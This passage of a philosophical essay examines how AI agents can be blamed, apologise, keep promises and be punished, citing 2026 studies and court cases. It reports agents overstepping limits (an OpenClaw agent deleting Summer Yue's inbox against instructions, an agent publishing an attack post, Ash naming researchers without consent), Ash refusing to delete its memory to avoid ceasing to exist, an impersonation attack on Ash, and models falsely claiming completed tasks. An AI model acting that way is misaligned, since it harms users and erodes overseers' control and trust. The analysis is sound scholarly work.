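Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without its operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He had no activity logs from outside GitHub, so he had to rely on clues such as the timing, the writing style and the type of apostrophe. He acknowledges that the operator's account could be invented.

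Ordinary records could have settled most of this. A dated history of SOUL.md would have shown when each line was added, and the operator's messages would have shown whether anyone ordered the attack. But the operator had switched between models from several companies, so no company had a complete record. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026) reported that the operator had deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account so that at least the public record would survive.

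Because the law cannot hold the agent itself responsible, someone else would have to answer for the attack. The law firm Bennett Jones points to those who deploy such agents. *The bot that bit back* (2026), from the German research institute HIIG, distinguishes responsibility for a harmful statement from responsibility for creating or running a system that can produce one. It suggests that the second kind may suit cases where no human decided what the agent would say. The missing records would then matter less. The operator says they gave the agent a public blog, told it to respond without asking, and kept it running for six days after the attack. We can criticise all of that without knowing who wrote "Don't stand down".

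We would still need to know who the operator was. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the physician and ethicist Adam Schiavi proposes that every agent acting in public should have a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who authorised it, and that its actions should be traceable to that person. The AI Act's logging rules would not have provided this, because a hobbyist's coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity.

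## Blame, apology and learning from mistakes

A log may show on Thursday that the agent read the wrong warranty on Monday, but the customer probably wants more than an accurate account. She tells the agent that it should have checked which version of the product she owned. Philosophers disagree about the purpose of such a complaint, and their two main answers require different things to persist.

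### Blame as a demand and blame as an influence

P. F. Strawson argued in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that blame rests on feelings such as resentment, which respond to the goodwill or ill will that people show us. A stranger who steps on your hand by accident may hurt you as much as one who does it out of contempt, but you would normally resent only the contempt. He contrasted such reactions with an "objective attitude", in which we see a person as someone to manage, cure or train.

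Stephen Darwall developed the idea that to blame someone is to make a demand of them. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he imagines a man standing on your foot. You could tell him, as any bystander could, that your pain is bad and that he is well placed to end it. Or you could demand that he get off, because you are entitled to insist on it. The demand assumes that he can recognise your authority and hold himself to what you ask. Michael McKenna, in *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012), compares blame to a turn in a conversation. The wrongdoer's act shows how he regards someone, others respond to that attitude by blaming him, and he replies with an excuse, a justification or an apology.

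On this account, nothing may have to persist after the conversation ends, because the agent could hear, understand and answer the complaint within a single session. The difficulty is that Thursday's session has to answer for something an earlier session did. Persistence afterwards matters if the agent's reply includes a commitment, such as to check the product version in future. If the customer returns on Saturday and the new session has no record of Thursday's reply, she has to make her demand again.

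For Schlick and Smart, a complaint has to improve later conduct. In Smart's example, scolding a schoolboy for not doing his homework may help if he is lazy, but it is useless if he can't understand the work. The boy's new habits have to last, but he may forget the scolding, just as the retrained agent in version D may have no record of the customer. Vargas justifies the general practice of blaming, so the customer would not have to show that her own complaint will improve anything. But if complaints never improved agents, this justification for blaming them would fail.

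Victoria McGeer brings the two accounts closer together. She argues that people's ability to respond to moral reasons depends partly on others continuing to expect it of them, so blame helps to build the ability it appeals to. Blame does this when the wrongdoer understands the demand and behaves differently because of it. On her view, an agent would need both to understand the complaint when the customer makes it and to carry something of it into later sessions.

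### Four routes from a complaint to better conduct

In response to the customer's complaint, the agent could correct itself within the session or store a note for later ones. Someone could also change the agent's instructions or retrain its model.

| Route | Who or what learns | How far the lesson spreads | Is the blamed agent the one that improves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction within the session | The current session | No further | Yes, if the mistake happened in the same session |
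| Stored note | Later sessions that read the note | To one customer's conversations, or to everyone the agent serves | Yes, if we blame the assembled agent; no, if we blame Monday's session |
| Changed instruction | Usually the manager, who then tells the agent | To all the shop's customers | Its conduct improves, though someone else may have seen the need |
| Retraining | The model, from examples its developer selects | To every business that uses the new version | Yes, along with many agents that did nothing wrong |

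A correction made during a session takes effect at once but is easy to lose. *MindMemOS* (2026), a paper on a memory system for agents, explains that users often correct an agent mid-task without asking it to update its memory, so the correction stays buried in the conversation. In one test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher posed as the owner of the OpenClaw agent Ash by changing a display name on Discord. Ash noticed that the account's ID did not match and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the first attempt. There, Ash accepted the false name and followed an instruction to delete its memory and persona files.

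An agent can record a lesson from its own mistake where its later sessions can read it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence work, told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting on her email. Fortune (2026) reported that it began deleting her inbox anyway, and that she had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the agent as telling her afterwards that it remembered her instruction and had violated it. It apologised, said "It won't happen again," and reported that it had written a hard rule into its memory to show the plan and get explicit approval before acting. But Yue had already given it much the same rule, so storing the rule protects against forgetting it but does much less to stop the agent from ignoring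 it.

A changed instruction usually spreads more evenly. If the shop's manager adds "check the product version first" to the agent's standing instructions, every session receives that line and customers who never complained benefit, though the manager has done most of the learning. An OpenClaw agent can edit its own instructions, so it could make the change itself, but the shop might not want an annoyed customer to be able to trigger such edits.

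Retraining has the widest reach, but a single complaint has little effect on it, and later training may undo the lesson. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model a learner that picks up rules of conduct from human rewards and then trains in a setting that rewards only finished tasks. The more experience of human rewards it has, the more task-only training it takes to reverse what it learned. Limited memory makes the learning easier to reverse. They tested this on small neural networks and say their experiments do not establish that deployed language models work the same way.

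### How often corrected agents repeat a mistake

Recent experiments give some idea of how far Yue could rely on her agent's new rule. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied 32 long transcripts of one user working with coding agents and found 142 cases in which an agent went against a correction from the user. They used these cases to build 19 new tasks, which six models attempted. The tasks included 29 checks on whether an agent followed preferences the user had already expressed, such as cleaning up temporary files.

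With no information about the preferences, the models complied on 31.6% of the checks. A memory system called Mem0, which searched records of past corrections and supplied the relevant ones, raised compliance to 42.5%. Putting all the user's rules into the context raised it to 55.0%. Forgetting therefore explains only part of the problem. Sometimes an agent acknowledged a correction or repeated the rule in its plan, and then broke the rule.

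Compliance was highest, at 70.1%, when each rule came with explicit criteria and a separate check compared the agent's behaviour with them. Some of that compliance was therefore due to the check rather than the agent itself. Larger tests with simulated users showed a similar pattern. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol broke at least one preference in every round with no memory, in 93.0% of rounds with Mem0, and in 39.2% with the researchers' own system of rules and checks. Even with that system, users would have had to repeat their corrections fairly often.

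A user who wants a lasting correction is better off asking the agent to change its stored notes than settling for its agreement in conversation. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests agents that go along with a user's claim, save it and rely on it in later conversations. OpenClaw's rate of later failures fell only from 37.9% to 35.1% when the user took the claim back in conversation, but fell to 31.6% when the user had the agent edit the stored note.

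Even the agent's notes may misstate what it and the customer settled. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) found that the stored memories of an agent called Hermes kept outdated values in 27% to 47% of cases after the user had revised them. Across Hermes and a second agent, 86% to 100% of the stored proposals that a user had never acknowledged appeared as confirmed information. The shop's customer objected to Monday's answer from the start, but the agent's notes might record that she had accepted it.

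### Whether retraining is the agent's own learning

A critic could object that retraining is repair by the developer, who hears the complaint, decides what went wrong and adjusts the model, and that the agent itself learns nothing from being blamed. Strawson would presumably count this as managing or training something, which he contrasted with blaming someone. The objection seems right about Cursor's process, which turns users' reactions into numerical rewards. The model becomes less likely to do what users disliked, but nothing in the process requires it to work out why.

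Other methods give the agent a larger part. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, had agents review the record of a failed task, work out a lesson and write up to 24 training examples for themselves, with no stronger model to teach them. Software then used the examples to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the original weights unchanged.

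The researchers tested the method on 185 earlier mistakes, giving the agent the same tasks three times. With adapters, the agent succeeded on 52 the first time, and 40 of those repairs still worked the second time and 35 the third. An agent that tried again without a lesson succeeded on 42, then 22, then 18. The lessons helped the repairs last, but even with them the agent failed to fix most of the mistakes.

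People need outside help to learn too. A child does not choose how her brain stores a lesson, and her parents and teachers decide many of the lessons she receives. If her learning is still her own, an agent's learning can be its own even when a developer is involved. A better test is whether the agent's own understanding of what went wrong produces the change. By this test, the method used by Kansal and colleagues has a much better claim to be learning than Cursor's. The agent can still misunderstand what went wrong, and Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) warn in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that a faulty lesson can shape later experience and then reappear in new lessons drawn from it.

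This still only partly resembles human learning. The agent relies on a user, a grader or its own evaluation to detect the failure. The original model makes the first attempt at every task, and an adapter loads only if that attempt fails. In the shop, the agent could therefore give the next customer the same wrong answer before the adapter loaded, whereas a clerk who had learned from Monday's mistake would not have to repeat it first.

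### Apologies and what stands behind them

In October 2024, a user began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that it had given them a wrong answer the other day, which had cost them $130. Copilot said it was really sorry, said it understood how frustrating this was, and offered to find the correct information if the user named the topic. It had only the user's word that it had given the answer, and no record of what the answer was. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, use this and similar exchanges to argue that chatbots can offer only rote apologies. They compare these apologies to a bank's recorded message apologising to callers for the delay.

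At the other extreme, the weightiest kind of apology is what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, for which he lists twelve features. Three of them depend on memory or something like it: the apology acknowledges the facts, it comes from the party responsible, and that party commits to reform and redress. Perfect recall would not make most of the others any easier for a chatbot. They include accepting responsibility, sharing the moral principles at stake, regarding the victim as a moral agent, feeling sorrow or guilt, and meaning what one says. Smith treats the list as an ideal, so an apology can fall well short of it and still be genuine.

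Magnus and colleagues therefore need further arguments to show that chatbots cannot apologise at all. They hold that chatbots have neither beliefs nor intentions, and that even if they did, their beliefs would not be truly first-person. A chatbot writes "I" because the text it learned from is full of first-person language, whereas someone who apologises has to think of the wrong as their own. An apology also repairs a relationship, so whoever apologises must be able to make plans, sustain the relationship and intend to change. Many chatbots lack the memory this requires, since they keep nothing once the user closes the window. But they add that even if a chatbot did better after apologising, this would not show that the apology had expressed a decision to improve.

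So the lack of memory plays only a small part in the argument, and a human case suggests that this is right. A drunkard who broke a neighbour's window and doesn't remember it can still apologise when he sees the glass the next morning. He has to believe that he broke the window, care that he did, and remember his apology long enough to pay for the repair. Giving a chatbot a memory would help it with the last of these but, if Magnus and colleagues are right about what chatbots lack, would do little for the other two.

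Memory could do more about another of the paper's complaints, that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user expresses a grievance, whether or not there are grounds for it. An agent that checked the log first could decline to apologise for something it had not done. The customer could then treat an apology as some evidence that the agent was at fault, even if it felt no remorse. Magnus and colleagues accept that a better chatbot might credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors. At present the signal is weak. After the agent MJ Rathbun apologised to Scott Shambaugh, the software developer Simon Willison observed that it seemed to be carrying on as before across other open-source projects.

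Users may not notice the difference between a credible apology and a fluent one. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) studied which kinds of apology people prefer from chatbots: rote, empathic or explanatory. According to Magnus and colleagues, recent research suggests that users prefer apologies that give explanatory detail and express empathy. A language model can do both whether or not its behaviour will change.

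In *Words Without Consequence*, an essay in The Atlantic, MIT professor Deb Roy (2026) argues that social sanctions, legal penalties and damage to reputation normally tie speech to consequences. In a passage quoted by MIT News, Roy says that these forces presuppose "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse by what they say", and that language models provide no such agent.

This sets two conditions, and memory bears mainly on continuity. The assembled agent could be continuous enough for many purposes, but that wouldn't mean its future could go better or worse for it. A filing cabinet may last for decades and never have anything to lose, while a man with severe amnesia can lose his savings or his friends over something he has forgotten saying. Roy's argument depends at least as much on whether the agent has interests as on whether it remembers, and the same question arises about penalties.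 The shop does have something to lose. If it stands behind its agent's apology and refunds the $240, the apology costs the shop money, though it costs the agent nothing.

### The agent that would not delete its memory

The most detailed case of an agent being blamed comes from Shapira and colleagues. Without being told to, the agent, Ash, posted on Discord and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, about its first week of sending emails. The post named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, publicly complained of a privacy violation. Ash apologised, said it should have asked, and offered to redact the name or remove the list.

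This was a proportionate response to a real wrong, but Alex was testing how far guilt could push Ash and rejected the response. Alex demanded the whole document, which Ash provided, and then insisted that only deleting everything would protect people's privacy. Ash removed the researchers' names, email addresses and research descriptions from its MEMORY.md file and daily logs. When Alex asked to inspect MEMORY.md, Ash would not show the full file but offered a record of what it had removed. Ash then offered to delete the file but withdrew the offer as disproportionate, and Alex accused it of lying again. Finally, Alex told Ash to leave the server. Ash agreed and began turning away other users. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to block messages and replied whenever someone new addressed it.

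Another researcher, Adam, then caught Ash in a contradiction. Ash had assured people that "the record is gone", but in a separate private conversation it had acknowledged knowing Alex. The names were no longer in its files, but they were still in the current session's context, which contained the whole conversation. Ash explained this difference correctly, but by then the explanation looked evasive.

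Alex offered to forgive Ash if it deleted MEMORY.md. Ash refused, saying it would not "cease existing as a coherent agent" in return for forgiveness, and still refused when another agent argued that wiping a memory does not end an identity. After Ash had spent more than an hour committing to leave, its owner, Chris, told it that the server was Ash's and that it could kick out anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash immediately agreed to stay.

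Because Ash had stored the names, it could remove them and show what it had changed. An agent with no memory would have lost the names at the end of the session, but the posts would have stayed online and the agent would not have known about them in later sessions. Alex could also demand more because Ash stored information, and whenever Ash failed to mention a copy, the omission looked like a lie. Ash could have avoided much of this by saying at the start that it had removed the names from its files but could still read them in the conversation.

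Deleting the whole file would also have undermined the apology. Ash's later sessions needed some record that it had named people without their consent, and that someone had objected, to avoid doing it again. A general rule, such as "ask before naming anyone in a public post", would have kept the lesson and protected the researchers' privacy. Preserving that lesson is a better reason for keeping MEMORY.md than the one Ash gave, which is poor evidence that Ash cared about its own survival.

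Shapira and colleagues conclude that Ash confused making amends with obeying the person it had wronged. Alex was both the injured party and the judge of every remedy, so the demands had no natural limit as long as Ash answered each rejection by offering more. Even with better memory, Ash would not have known when it had done enough. Someone with the authority to decide that had to tell it, and Chris could have done so an hour earlier.

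## Promises made by an agent that will not remember them

Ash kept saying that it would stop responding, but it had no way to ensure that it would. The shop's agent made a more ordinary promise on Monday, to give the customer a review by Friday. When an agent has to answer for a past action, a complaint usually prompts it to check the record, but a promise has to affect what the agent does later, when there may be nobody to prompt it.

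### The stages of a promise

| Stage | In the refund case | What has to persist |
|---|---|---|
| Utterance | Monday's session says it will review the matter by Friday | Nothing yet, but the session needs some idea of what will happen after it ends |
| Acceptance | The customer agrees to wait | The terms, which she can remember as well as the shop can |
| Interval | Tuesday to Thursday | What the agent promised, to whom and by when, and any later change |
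| Performance | A session carries out the review | The promise has to reach a session that runs by Friday and is able to do the work |
| Response to a breach | She complains on Saturday | Evidence of the promise, and somebody who can answer for it |

The customer has a part in the promise too, because she has to accept it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), Darwall compares a promise to a gift because neither can be given to someone who refuses it. Once she agrees to wait, she also knows the terms and could prove them with a screenshot. But remembering them will not get the review started on Wednesday. She would have to chase the shop, which the promise was supposed to spare her.

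*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls a promise of later action an empty commitment if nothing in the agent's set-up can carry it out. In version A of the refund case, where nothing carries over, "I will review this by Friday" is empty. So is "a colleague will call you back" from an agent that cannot contact any colleagues. If the agent has a suitable tool, the promise is feasible, but the agent still has to anchor it by using the tool before its turn ends, for example by setting a reminder.

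Tang and colleagues put 293 requests, such as a reminder to pay the rent, to four small open models and to GPT-6.1 Sol. When the models had no tools and no information about their own set-up, the small ones failed in 45.9% of replies. Mostly they promised something impossible, but in 8.7% of replies they claimed to have already done what the user asked. The automatic checker wrongly flagged some replies, and after a cautious correction the failure rate is at least 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies, though it also judged the answers. It usually said it could not do what the user wanted.

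Telling the small models that they ran only when the user wrote to them reduced their failure rate to 25.0%. The same kind of information made no difference when they had a scheduler. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details, they still failed to use the scheduler for 7.6% of the promises that needed it. A shop that runs a small model to save money should therefore check that its agent has set a reminder whenever it makes a promise.

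### Whether a speaker who will forget can promise

Hume found it mysterious that saying certain words could create a duty, and compared this to transubstantiation. He concluded that promising is a human convention, which people maintain because they all gain from relying on one another. Rawls compared promising to a game with rules. Under the rules, someone who says "I promise" voluntarily, in the right circumstances, must do what he said unless he has a recognised excuse. Rawls argued that if the practice is just and the person has accepted its benefits, it would be unfair of him to ignore its rules.

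On this view, an agent that forgets its promise has still made one, just as a batter who hits a home run and then loses his memory has still scored. The practice of promising could treat forgetting as an excuse, but it would be of little use if it excused people who knew in advance that they would forget. Rawls's condition about benefits is harder to meet, because Monday's session gains nothing from the customer's patience. The shop does gain a calmer customer who may come back, so Rawls's argument applies more easily to the shop than to the session.

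Scanlon objects that a broken promise mainly wrongs the person it lets down, not everyone who relies on the practice of promising. He bases the duty to keep a promise on the assurance it gives. Roughly, if I deliberately lead you to expect that I will do something, knowing that you want to be sure of it, and we both know this, I must do it unless you release me or I have a special justification.

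If I promise you something and hide that I know I will forget it, I still owe you the act because I gave you the assurance, but I have also misled you from the start. If I admit that I will forget by tomorrow, you have no reason to expect anything, and on Scanlon's account I have probably not promised at all. An agent that says "I won't remember this, but I have put it in the manager's calendar" can be honest and still give the customer something to rely on.

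An old objection to theories of this kind is that they are circular. You trust me because my promise binds me, but according to the theory it binds me only because you trust me. The customer can avoid this circle by trusting the calendar. But she would then be relying on the shop's system much as she relies on a train timetable, and it is less clear that the agent has bound itself to anything.

David Owens thinks a promise gives authority to the person who receives it. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require you to drive me, and Owens holds that people often want this authority for its own sake. Seana Shiffrin also regards promising as a power to bind oneself, but thinks people need it to have close relationships on equal terms. Such a right can outlast everyone's memory of it, so a customer who was promised a review on Friday is still entitled to it even if everyone at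 the shop has forgotten.

On this view, a promise depends on whether the speaker has the authority it hands over. Monday's session will have ended by Friday, so it cannot give the customer any say over what it does then. But it can give her a say over what the shop does, if the shop has authorised it to make such promises.

Liberman (2022), in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, argues that a promise expresses a resolution. Resolving to do something commits a person to doing it, other things being equal, and anyone who publicly expresses a resolution takes on that commitment even if he has not made the resolution. An insincere promise is therefore still binding. Someone who expects to forget can promise sincerely if he resolves to get the thing done and sets up a reminder. It is less clear whether a language model's "I will" expresses a resolution or only resembles the words of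 people who have one. Magnus and colleagues, who deny that chatbots have intentions, would presumably say it only resembles them.

None of these theories requires a speaker to remember a promise later for it to count as one. A speaker who knows he will forget and does nothing about it is insincere, but that is a fault in what he does when he promises, and he can correct it by writing a note.

### Keeping a promise or following an instruction

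Imagine a patient who has just had a sedative that will stop him remembering the next hour. He promises his sister that he will phone their mother at six, and writes on his hand that he has promised this. At six he reads the note and phones. Most people would say he has kept his promise, though he cannot remember making it.

If he had written only "Phone Mum at six", he would probably still have phoned, but without knowing that he owed the call to anyone. This would matter if the plan changed, for example if his brother told him not to bother. He would know from the full note that only Ruth could let him off, but with the short one he might take his brother's word for it, and it would not occur to him to apologise to Ruth if he missed the call.

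An agent's notes can record a promise as a bare instruction, such as "Review warranty case by Friday." A fuller note would add that the agent promised this to a particular customer, that only she can release the shop from it, and that someone must tell her if the review will be late. To keep a promise, rather than just follow an instruction, the agent must treat the act as something it owes to a particular person and adjust correctly when circumstances change. A critic could object that the fuller note is just a longer instruction, since the session obeys a text in both cases, but people also learn the rules of promising from others.

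*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond when someone cancels a task they have promised to do. In a simulated office chat, an agent promises a colleague, say Alice, that it will book a room once the agenda is final. The agent should drop the task if Alice or a person she has named later cancels it, but if another colleague does, it should keep the promise or check with Alice.

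Six models failed in different ways. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, carried out the promised task in 69% of runs after Alice herself had cancelled it. GPT-6.1 Sol never did this, but it dropped the promise in 83% of runs when a colleague directly told it to. It apparently treated the promise as an instruction that a later instruction could replace. Adding a one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a promise raised GPT-6.1 Sol's overall accuracy from 50% to 81%.

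Preventing the two mistakes took different information. The larger open model and GPT-6.1 Sol were less likely to obey the wrong person when given a one-sentence rule about who can release a promise, but the rule did not stop the small models from acting on cancelled promises. A record of whether the promise still stood helped them. When the agents kept this record themselves, four of the five models tested stopped acting on cancelled promises. The note in version C does not name the customer and has no place to record that she has changed her mind.

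A session that acts on a full note is therefore doing more than following an instruction. Its position still differs somewhat from the patient's, because he is plainly the same man who made the promise. The session is more like a new employee who finds a departed colleague's promise in the file and honours it on the firm's behalf, though she never gave her own word.

### Whether the chatbot itself can be bound

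Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that the company cannot always be treated as the one who promises. Promises create duties to particular people. If I promise to mow your lawn and don't, you have a complaint against me that a passer-by does not. When a chatbot breaks a promise, the user has this kind of complaint, but the chatbot seems unable to answer for it and nobody else seems to be the right target. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

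In Löhr's main example, a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa promises to buy a product when it becomes available, but doesn't do so. The user asks Amazon why. Amazon can check whether the software works, but it cannot see the reasons for this particular failure, so it replies that the device is not defective and is still learning. Löhr accepts that Amazon is responsible for orders placed through Alexa and for racist remarks, but not for most of what a learning assistant says. He thinks we must either say that chatbots do not really make promises, which leaves us without good words for what they do, or broaden our idea of responsibility to include them, which he prefers.

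This argument seems weaker for the shop. A company can owe something to a particular person, as it does under any customer contract, even when it cannot explain why its staff failed to deliver. The excuse that the device is still learning also fails in version A, because that agent will never learn from its mistakes. Löhr's case is stronger for promises that a company could not keep in the chatbot's place. If a companion app promises to be more patient with a lonely user, a refund from its maker would not give the user what was promised.

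Others doubt that chatbots can be bound by their words at all. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can sanction it. Assertion is a social practice with norms, and a speaker whom nobody can penalise for breaking them is not taking part. Language models trained to be accurate may meet the first requirement, but Butlin and Viebahn think they fail the second.

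A passage that Löhr quotes sets out three conditions for this kind of sanction: listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. On this account, the early systems LaMDA and Sparrow do not meet the third condition because they have no interests, so nothing can be good or bad for them.

Their paper is about assertion, but the argument should extend to promises, which are at least as much a matter of social norms. The function would have to change from describing the world to assuring someone about a future act. Timing would also matter more. A listener can challenge a false statement in the same session, but nobody can complain of a broken promise until the time for keeping it has passed, and by then the session in which it was made has ended. Whoever makes the promise must therefore last past the deadline.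 Memory could help an agent do that and could make it sensitive to its record, but it would not give the agent anything to lose.

A dying man can make a promise even though nobody may be able to penalize him by the time he breaks it, so the requirement cannot be that a penalty is likely in every case. He is still the kind of being that others can sanction, whereas the agent is not, if Butlin and Viebahn are right. They allow that people can use AI systems to make assertions by proxy, and the same idea suits the refund case, where the shop makes the promise through words the agent produces.

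### How often agents do what they were going to do

Some invented figures show how quickly small failures add up. Suppose the shop's agent records a promise with probability 0.95. If it has recorded the promise, a later session retrieves it with probability 0.9, and if it has retrieved it, acts on it with probability 0.9. The chance that the agent keeps the promise is:

0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.77

If an agent has a 77% chance of keeping each of ten promises, and they succeed or fail independently, it has about a 7% chance of keeping all ten. For a 90% chance of keeping all ten, each step involved in keeping a promise would have to work about 99.65% of the time.

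Real failures often have a common cause, such as a scheduler that has stopped working. In the extreme case, where the ten promises are either all kept or all broken, the chance of keeping them all rises to 77%, but the chance of breaking them all is 23%. A separate check may therefore help more than a slightly better memory. If a manager reviews the open promises and rescues 80% of those the agent would have missed, the shop keeps about 95% of its promises, and its chance of keeping all ten rises to 62%.

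Prospective memory is psychologists' term for the ability to carry out an intention later, at the right moment. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a test of it from research on people. An agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps, choosing everyday activities while watching for the moment to do any of 81 other tasks, such as taking medicine at nine in the evening. Some tasks depend on news that the agent sees only if it checks its email or another source.

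Liu and Gabriel scored eight models on a scale that penalises both missed tasks and unnecessary actions. The average score was highest, at 65.1%, when agents could decide whether to receive regular prompts to check for news. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% under this arrangement. Tasks announced on one day and due on a later day were harder, and agents did no more than half of them on time under any arrangement. Automatic prompts every half hour more than doubled unnecessary actions compared with no prompts.

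A memory system designed to track pending tasks does better. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulated week to test a system that keeps a list of pending intentions, checks each new event against it, and removes a one-off task once the agent has acted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 43% of the tasks on time without a memory system and 70% with this one. In one example, the user cancelled a planned call to an insurance desk. The new system dropped the task, while an ordinary memory system later suggested making the call.

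Finding the right information does not guarantee that the agent will act on it. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with conversations in which, for example, a user mentions putting a cello in a taxi's boot and much later says that they have arrived. When asked directly about such facts, GPT-4o answered at least 98% of the time, even in very long conversations. But the share of conversations in which it gave the necessary warning unprompted fell from over 90% to under 40% as they grew longer. If the shop's agent were like this, it could say on Thursday that it had promised a review and still not do the review on Friday.

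Agents are more likely to give a reminder when the user explicitly asks for one. On tasks like the one with the cello, GPT-4.1 gave the warning 57.4% of the time when the user had only mentioned the fact, and every time when the user had also asked for a reminder. In much longer conversations, the figures were 31.5% and 80.6%. A promise is also explicit, so an agent should be more likely to act on it than on a passing remark, as long as its notes record it as a promise.

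Agents can also lose track of an intention within a single reply. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models a formatting rule along with other work, such as arithmetic problems. The models followed the rule less often as the work increased, and compliance dropped most for rules about how to end the reply. When the prompt highlighted the rule and repeated it at the end, the models followed it at least 90% of the time.

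Models newer than most of these will probably do better, but a shop can already schedule a session for Friday morning with the promise at the top of the agent's context. Someone still has to make sure the scheduler works.

### Pleading forgetfulness

Suppose Friday passes without the promised review, and on Saturday the agent explains that it has no memory of earlier conversations. *Forgetting and blame* (Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) reports seven experiments, with 6,181 participants, on how people judge forgetting as an excuse. Participants usually blamed people more when those people attributed a failure to forgetting, because they thought the person could and should have prevented it. The excuse also affected participants' views about compensation.

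Forgetting reduced blame only when the person had made an effort to remember or had a cognitive impairment that made remembering harder. The shop could easily have prevented its agent's failure by giving it a calendar. This is so even if the agent seems to resemble the impaired person, since without storage it could not have preserved the promise by trying harder. If people judge companies as they judged the individuals in these experiments, saying "our assistant doesn't retain conversations" will make the customer angrier with the shop. The shop would do better to show her that the agent had set a reminder that failed.

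### Who the law binds

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a grandmother's death, that customers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this. The airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded damages of about 650 Canadian dollars. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the answer, so it made no difference what the chatbot could remember.

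A German appeal court has since reached a similar result. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a cosmetic medicine company's website chatbot falsely told consumers that the company's two doctors were specialists in the field. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors responsible as the company's managing directors and refused to treat the chatbot as a third party. It prohibited the false claims but allowed a further appeal. In California, a 2025 law prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

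DLA Piper thinks the two rulings may point towards strict liability, which would make companies answer for their chatbots' statements however careful they had been. *Moffatt* doesn't go that far, because it based liability on the airline's lack of care. Both cases concerned false information, not a promise to do something later. The customer's claim for her $240 resembles Moffatt's, because she also lost money by relying on a wrong answer.

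The promise of a review is less certain to be enforceable, because courts in common-law countries often decline to enforce a promise if the person who received it gave nothing in return. But if the shop had no means of carrying out a review when its agent promised one, the customer could argue that the agent misled her on Monday about what the shop could do. She would not have to show that anyone at the shop had forgotten anything.

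## Punishment and deterrence

Air Canada had to pay damages for what its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, but nothing happened to the chatbot. If a court ordered the shop to refund the $240, the shop's agent would be unaffected too. Whether it would be useful to punish the agent as well depends on the purpose of the punishment.

### What each purpose requires

Retribution gives wrongdoers what they deserve. General deterrence discourages offences by making a penalty known in advance, while specific deterrence relies on the offender having already been punished. Reform changes the offender's dispositions, and incapacitation takes away the means to offend again.

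| Purpose | What has to last | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution | The wrongdoer, from the act to the punishment | Whatever misled the customer on Monday must bear the penalty |
| General deterrence | The threat, in a form the agent knows about when it decides | Each session reads what will happen if it misleads someone |
| Specific deterrence | Some effect of the earlier penalty | A later session reads about the penalty, or training has changed the model |
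| Reform | The changed disposition | The agent reads warranties more carefully, with or without a record of Monday |
| Incapacitation | The restriction | The agent can no longer reject claims |

Retribution is the most demanding purpose of punishment. Hu and Rong's *Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability* draws on H. L. A. Hart's view that whoever acted must suffer the punishment, and on Joel Feinberg's that punishment expresses condemnation, which needs a recipient who can understand it. The shop could perhaps restore Monday's session from its transcript to punish it. But if the session cannot suffer, this would achieve nothing, and if it can, a mistake about a warranty hardly justifies restoring it to make it suffer.

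Incapacitation depends least on memory. A clerk who has lost access to the till cannot take money from it, whether or not he remembers why he lost access. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) treats limits on what an agent may do as one counterpart of barring a firm from a market, and suggests making the limits stricter or longer after repeated violations. These limits fail if the agent can continue operating under another account.

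### Knowing about a threat

General deterrence requires someone to know about the threat of a penalty when deciding what to do, but not to remember a past penalty. A parking sign can deter a driver who has never had a ticket, or who has forgotten every ticket he has had, provided he reads the sign. An AI agent that carries nothing over between sessions can also know about a threat, because its operator can put it in the agent's context each time.

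For an agent that relies on notes to carry information between sessions, specific deterrence works much like general deterrence. Thursday's session might read that Monday's session lost its power to issue refunds after misleading a customer. Thursday's session did not go through the penalty itself, so the note affects it much as news of another agent's punishment would.

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker set out a simple condition for deterrence. A threat deters an act when

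p × L > g

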